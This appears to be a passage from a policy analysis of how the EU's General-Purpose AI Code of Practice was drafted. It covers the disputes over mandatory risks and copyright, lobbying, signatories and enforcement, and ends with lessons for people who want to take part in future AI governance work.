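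COMMUNIA also concluded that the final Code had dropped all commitments to public disclosure. This is right about the copyright policy but overstates the loss for crawlers. In March the drafters mentioned publication only as an example of how a company might inform rightsholders about its crawlers. In July they made it part of the commitment, together with automatic notice of updates.

### Too narrow, or too broad?

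In March 2025, eight current and former members of the European Parliament, including negotiators of the AI Act, told Commissioner Virkkunen of their "great concern" that the drafts narrowed the law. Civil society organisations also sent her a joint letter, published by CDT (2025), warning that the Code would be a poor model for later technical standards if it included fundamental rights only for information.

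The argument depends on the chairs' reading of "specific", which excludes risks that lesser models also pose. CDT replied that the Act's definition includes fundamental rights, that a recital lists bias and discrimination as examples, and that under the Act risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. It also cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. If that holds generally, discrimination can grow with capability, and even the chairs' test would not exclude it.

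The drafters had said that other laws dealt better with the optional risks, so CDT examined those laws. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights. How the data protection rules apply to models was still under discussion. The AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems fall mainly on the firms that build products, and these firms often cannot fix a fault in the underlying model. This is a strong reply to the claim that other laws fill the gap, but it is weaker as a reading of "specific", because CDT's approach gives that word little meaning.

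Industry made the opposite complaint. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft wrote that its requirements went beyond the scope of the Act. Bruegel (2025), a Brussels economics think tank, found even the third draft "unnecessarily restrictive" on copyright. Lawyers at William Fry saw a problem in the final version for companies that did not sign, according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. The worry is understandable, because if the authorities come to judge companies against a voluntary text, its extra demands may in effect apply to companies that never accepted them.

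Outside evaluation best supports the charge that the Code overreached, because Article 55 requires testing but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The chairs relied on their reading of a recital. The demotion of discrimination best supports the opposite charge, so both sets of critics had a point, though about different provisions. The Parliament's lead members on the Act later judged that the Act's core protections had remained in the Code. That is a fair description of the safety chapter's main duties, but less so of its treatment of fundamental rights.

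### Pressure from Washington

The US government backed the companies' complaints. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" the technology. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to taxes and fines on US technology firms. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Bloomberg reported in late April that the US Mission to the EU had written a letter in which it called the Code too burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act.

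The letter came too late to explain the third draft in March, but the February threats came early enough to have influenced it. Also in February, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden", which may have mattered as much. The final text was weaker than the third draft on datasets but firmer on opt-outs and pirate sites, and it kept outside evaluation. If Washington's letter had decided the outcome, the final text would probably have been weaker throughout. The Commission did not grant the pause either, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule.

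### Did the Code respect everyone's red lines?

In a later account of the drafting, Alexander Peukert, the copyright co-chair, says that the chairs adopted rules many stakeholders rejected, but that the final text reflected the red lines of all key actors.

The drafts support the first half of Peukert's description. The chairs required outside evaluation despite providers' objections, and removed discrimination from the mandatory list despite civil society's. Whether the second half holds depends on who counts as a key actor. Rightsholders lost the dataset check, the duty to publish a summary of the copyright policy, and the right to complain under the Code about the use of particular works. If any of those was a red line for them, the chairs crossed it. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025) reported that the industry association CCIA still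 saw a "disproportionate burden" in the final text. Most of the largest developers signed anyway. Peukert's description fits best if "key actors" means those who could have made the Code fail: the Commission, the member states and the leading providers.

Not all providers accepted the whole code. Twenty-six companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. By the start of August 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI. All the large developers that had signed were still on it.

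Private access did not guarantee a signature. Of the eight model developers named in Peukert's log of meetings, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code, while Adobe, Alibaba, Hugging Face, Meta and Midjourney did not. Some of those five may have decided that they had no duties under the Act, or few enough to manage without the Code. Even so, the missing signatures count against the view that the meetings secured the companies' consent.

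### Enforcement and revision

The Commission sent its first information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its power to fine began. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about safety incidents. Such questions are an early step and do not establish that either company broke the law. The Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents, so the Commission could have asked these questions without the Code. The Code adds a more detailed standard for judging the answers. Signatories to its safety chapter promised to track relevant information before an incident happens, because the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices one.

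Energy data is one case where a drafting choice mattered later. The Act asks providers to document the known or estimated energy consumption of their models. In the second draft, the chairs also asked for the location of the hardware, the mix of energy sources and the estimated emissions from training. The final Code allows exemptions for energy data, which the European Ombudsman examined in an inquiry she closed on 8 October 2026.

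It is still hard to judge whether the Code has made any model safer. Most frontier companies signed it, but several already had their own safety frameworks, so the Code did not necessarily cause any good practice seen after August 2025. Its effect depends heavily on the regulator's capacity. In their statement with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 people in total to carry out the AI Act. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, and warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

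The chairs also wanted regular revisions, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year cycle would bring the first revision in mid-2027. In August 2026 the European Commission was still offering the July 2025 text. Meanwhile, companies that signed can use the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up and the AI Office chairs, to discuss how to apply the text.

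## What did the work ask of participants, and what can a governance career take from it?

The thirteen chairs drafted the Code without pay while holding other jobs. Everyone else had to comment on long drafts at short notice, and few could find out whether their comments had changed anything. First-hand accounts are the best guide to what such work involves, but they cover some roles much better than others, and most come from people with their own past work or a cause to defend.

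### The chairs

The chairs had different backgrounds. Nuria Oliver had a doctorate in AI from MIT and 25 years' experience in universities, companies and NGOs, according to the European Commission's kick-off biographies. Campos (2025) introduced the safety chairs in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the finished text: Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded the UK government's AI Safety Institute, Alexander Zacherl had joined it early on, and Anka Reuel was a doctoral researcher at Stanford. The AI Office did not reserve the role for senior professors, or for specialists in EU law, since only two of the thirteen chairs were lawyers.

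The chairs held nearly all their meetings online, often at short notice and across time zones. They also had to agree the text with the Commission. *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*, Goethe University's article about Alexander Peukert's work on the copyright rules, reports that no draft went public before the Commission's hierarchy had dealt with it, and that officials sometimes sent back detailed comments. The article blames the Code's two-month delay mainly on this coordination and says the Commission's influence "can hardly be overstated". This is one chair's experience, and the Commission's copyright department was involved, so the safety chairs may have had more freedom. Luca Bertuzzi, an MLex journalist interviewed in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* (Jahangir, 2025), thought all the drafters had been under "immense political pressure".

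Peukert also received many requests for private meetings. The AI Office encouraged them, and according to the university they led to several useful clarifications. But they risked undue influence and damage to his reputation, so he published a list of the meetings.

Until July 2030 the chairs need the AI Office's written approval to disclose details of the drafting, but they can discuss the Code in general terms, as Marietje Schaake did in The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking the EU AI Act Code of Practice with Marietje Schaake* (2025). Anyone who takes on a similar role should expect years of public criticism that they can't fully answer. It would help if the AI Office worked with the drafters on a public report about what they had learned, including which meetings to open and how to handle corporate lobbying, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) proposed.

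### Participants and their claims of influence

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, describes its part in the drafting in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*. It joined all four working groups and commented in writing on several drafts, drawing on guidance about documentation and safety that it had already published. It reported that the final Code reflected "most of our recommendations", but this is its own assessment and it did not list the recommendations. The Code does contain two things it welcomed, a standard documentation form and outside evaluation of some models, although safety groups had also pressed for outside evaluation. Partnership on AI also said that the Code now covers risks to fundamental rights. This is only partly right, because those risks appear on the longer list of examples but not among the four mandatory risks.

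WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works with video, asked in March 2025 for stronger transparency and outside evaluation, a broader definition of systemic risk, and better protection of human rights. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), WITNESS welcomed a duty on providers to produce "publicly accessible documentation" of their models. The final text only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the documentation. WITNESS also wrote that the Code lacked a robust requirement for third-party evaluation and, one paragraph later, that it required third-party audits. Such slips are easy to make with three dense chapters, and they are a reason to check an organisation's account of its own influence against the text.

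Two days after the third draft came out, Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, published *EU AI Act* (2025), which objected to three of the four mandatory risks, all except cyberattacks. Its staff argued that science had not settled how to measure these risks, so a small open developer could never prove it had been careful enough, while a large company could at least produce something that looked relevant. They asked the chairs to move the three to the optional list, at least until the next review, but the chairs kept all three mandatory. The company supported other parts of the draft, including its more practical approach to copyright opt-outs.

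Academics have left fewer accounts of what they submitted, but the meeting list from Goethe University Frankfurt shows one way they took part. On 27 November 2024, the day before comments on the first draft were due, Peukert met a law professor from Regensburg and a researcher from the Fraunhofer institute IAIS to discuss a paper on memorisation, the tendency of language models to store passages of their training text. The list does not record what Peukert did with the paper.

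### Finding allies

Participants who wanted to work together first had to find out who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had asked for a full list of individual participants but not received one. She wrote down every name she saw on the screen during meetings and looked the people up afterwards "to see if they were like-minded or not". Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, helped outsiders follow the work by publishing notes on the copyright group's first meeting. The notes didn't name the speakers, in keeping with the Chatham House rule.

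Civil society organisations had different priorities, so like-minded people were harder to identify than the label "civil society" suggests. Laura Caroli, writing for CSIS, divided them into three groups: those worried about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, those defending privacy and fundamental rights in the shorter term, and rightsholders.

The safety groups wanted providers to examine a few powerful models in depth. In early 2025 a coalition that included the AI researcher Stuart Russell sent the chairs four demands, according to the news site Pulse-Z:

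- mandatory independent checks of models
- more time to assess risky systems before their release
- safety thresholds beyond which a model counts as too dangerous to use
- procedures for risks that nobody has foreseen

The final Code has close counterparts to at least two of them. The third draft made outside evaluation the general rule. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said providers must now set measurable risk thresholds and in principle withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable. Campos called the process "highly expert-driven" and the result a major success, partly because so few people know the field.

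Rights groups cared more about which harms were on the mandatory list. They saw the focus on four frontier risks, which Campos welcomed, as the Code's main fault. Rightsholders mostly wanted evidence. Nina George of the European Writers' Council said that without a title-by-title list of the works used in training, authors could neither file complaints nor check whether companies had respected their opt-outs.

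Joint action was still possible despite these differences. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Virkkunen about the third draft, has sixteen signatories, including Article 19 and other rights groups, the AI governance groups Pour Demain and The Future Society, the European Writers' Council, and several academics. They limited the letter to the demotion of risks to fundamental rights and of sexual abuse imagery, and pursued their other arguments separately. That was sensible, because a letter about the whole Code would have forced them to agree on which risks mattered most.

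### Staying or leaving

By February 2025 some academics and NGO staff were considering a walkout. Karine Caunes, who runs the organisation Digihumanism and edits the *European Law Journal*, told Pulse-Z that taking part was pointless if the process was only for show. Caunes stayed and signed the joint letter.

Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, left the drafting process on 2 April. According to Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European 'AI Code of Practice' negotiations*, it objected to "the absence of safeguards for the right to information" and to the industry's overwhelming influence. *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry* (De La Feld, 2025) reported that its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, said the Code had no concrete provision against the dangers AI poses to reliable information, and that the organisation would not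 play the useful idiot.

A civil society representative who stayed told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that continuing to take part let the organisers "rubber stamp" the result, but that the minimum standards might fall further if critics were absent. The signatories of the joint letter likewise feared that the chairs were under pressure to shrink the Code to win signatures, though they acknowledged that the process had "made many gains".

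In late March, a coalition of rightsholders came out against the third draft. Fortune (2025) described the coalition as including journalists, publishers, and the film and music industries. In a statement published by the French music producers' association UPFI (2025), Helen Smith of IMPALA, which represents independent music companies, said she would rather have no code. But rightsholders kept meeting Peukert in April and May.

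The walkout had no visible effect on the text. The final version has the same four mandatory risks as the third draft. Reporters Without Borders left three days after the last deadline for written comments, when it had little participation left to withdraw. The final text contained modest gains on fundamental rights, opt-outs and pirate sites, but nobody can show that they happened because other groups stayed. A creators' coalition that included the European Federation of Journalists still called the outcome "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives" on 30 July.

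On this evidence, a group that wants to change the wording does better to stay and object in public. Leaving makes more sense for an organisation that would lose credibility if its name helped to legitimise the result. Reporters Without Borders seems to have left for that reason, and a lack of effect on the text does not make that decision a mistake.

### Lessons for the next process

Participants had two weeks to comment, which was too little time to start the research. Partnership on AI could reuse published guidance, and Hugging Face could respond within two days because it had been making the same objection since the first draft. Someone who hopes to contribute to a future code should write the paper their comments will draw on before the call for participants appears, and set aside time for each draft, with some slack for delays.

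Asking for a specific edit also helps, though it doesn't always work. Google and Microsoft asked for discrimination to be moved to the optional list, and it was. Hugging Face asked for the same change for three other risks, without success. Both requests were easy to carry out, but only the first fitted the chairs' own reading of the AI Act. A precise request at least lets its author check later whether it succeeded.

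That makes knowledge of the law valuable even to technical experts. The joint letter is a good model. Its signatories answered each published justification for the third draft by citing the Act's articles and recitals or the companies' own safety frameworks. They got only part of what they wanted, so a good legal argument doesn't guarantee success. But the chairs could not have adopted a measure they believed the Act did not allow, however desirable it was.

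Participants should ask the drafters for a meeting early. The Open Future Foundation, the only digital-rights group on Peukert's list, met him on 26 February 2025, two weeks before the third draft came out. This advice rests on one chair's records and his university's account of how useful the meetings were, and other chairs may have been less willing to meet. The advice that anyone on the drafting side should publish a log of meetings from the start has the same limits. Pfister Fetz's method of finding allies is also one person's account, but it takes so little effort that it hardly needs more evidence.

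An organisation should decide, before the first draft appears, what would make it leave and by what date. This advice is an inference from the timing of the April walkout by Reporters Without Borders, which has not said that it wished it had left earlier. A threat to leave is most effective while the drafters can still change the text and want broad support for it. Setting a deadline in advance also spares staff from arguing about principle in the same fortnight they have to comment on a draft.

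### Where the work continues

The European Commission announced two advisory bodies on 1 June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Both offer work similar to what participants did on the Code, but with fixed terms and a formal role.

| | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 independent experts | 174, from civil society, academia and industry |
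| Main task | Advising on general-purpose AI models and alerting the AI Office to systemic risks | Advising the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| People from the Code process | Four former chairs | Staff of at least two organisations that signed the joint letter |

The four former chairs on the panel are Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, according to the European Commission's list of members. Drafting the Code may not have helped them get there, because experts of their standing would have been strong candidates anyway. Applications opened on 16 June 2025, before the Code was finished, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Peukert instead returned to observing the field as a scholar, and had already written a first academic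 article on the Code.

The panel is open to people from outside Europe, and its members include American, Canadian and Chinese nationals. The European Commission's (2025) main restriction was that candidates could not work for, or have a contract with, any provider of an AI system or general-purpose model, either when they applied or during their term. They also had to declare interests that might affect their independence, including those of close family members. A researcher who consults for an AI company may therefore have to choose between that income and a public advisory role.

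The forum received more than 700 applications for its 174 places, according to the European Commission. In November 2026 its members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Karolina Iwańska of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) is also a member. Both their organisations had signed the joint letter. But ECNL counted only 36 members from registered non-profits, about a fifth of the total, and complained that selection had taken nine months after applications closed (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). Small organisations will probably face some of the same problems in the forum as in the plenary.

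The AI Office itself needs technical staff. In July 2025 Bertuzzi said that it had been looking for a manager for its safety unit for almost a year and had not found a lead scientist either. This suggests that senior people with the right expertise were scarce, but it is little evidence of how hard it is to get a junior post.

People can no longer join the drafting of the later code on labelling AI-generated content, which the AI Office organised in much the same way. About 190 organisations signed it before the legal duties began to apply. Newcomers can start with something smaller. They have until 15 January 2027 to comment on the Commission's draft template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights.
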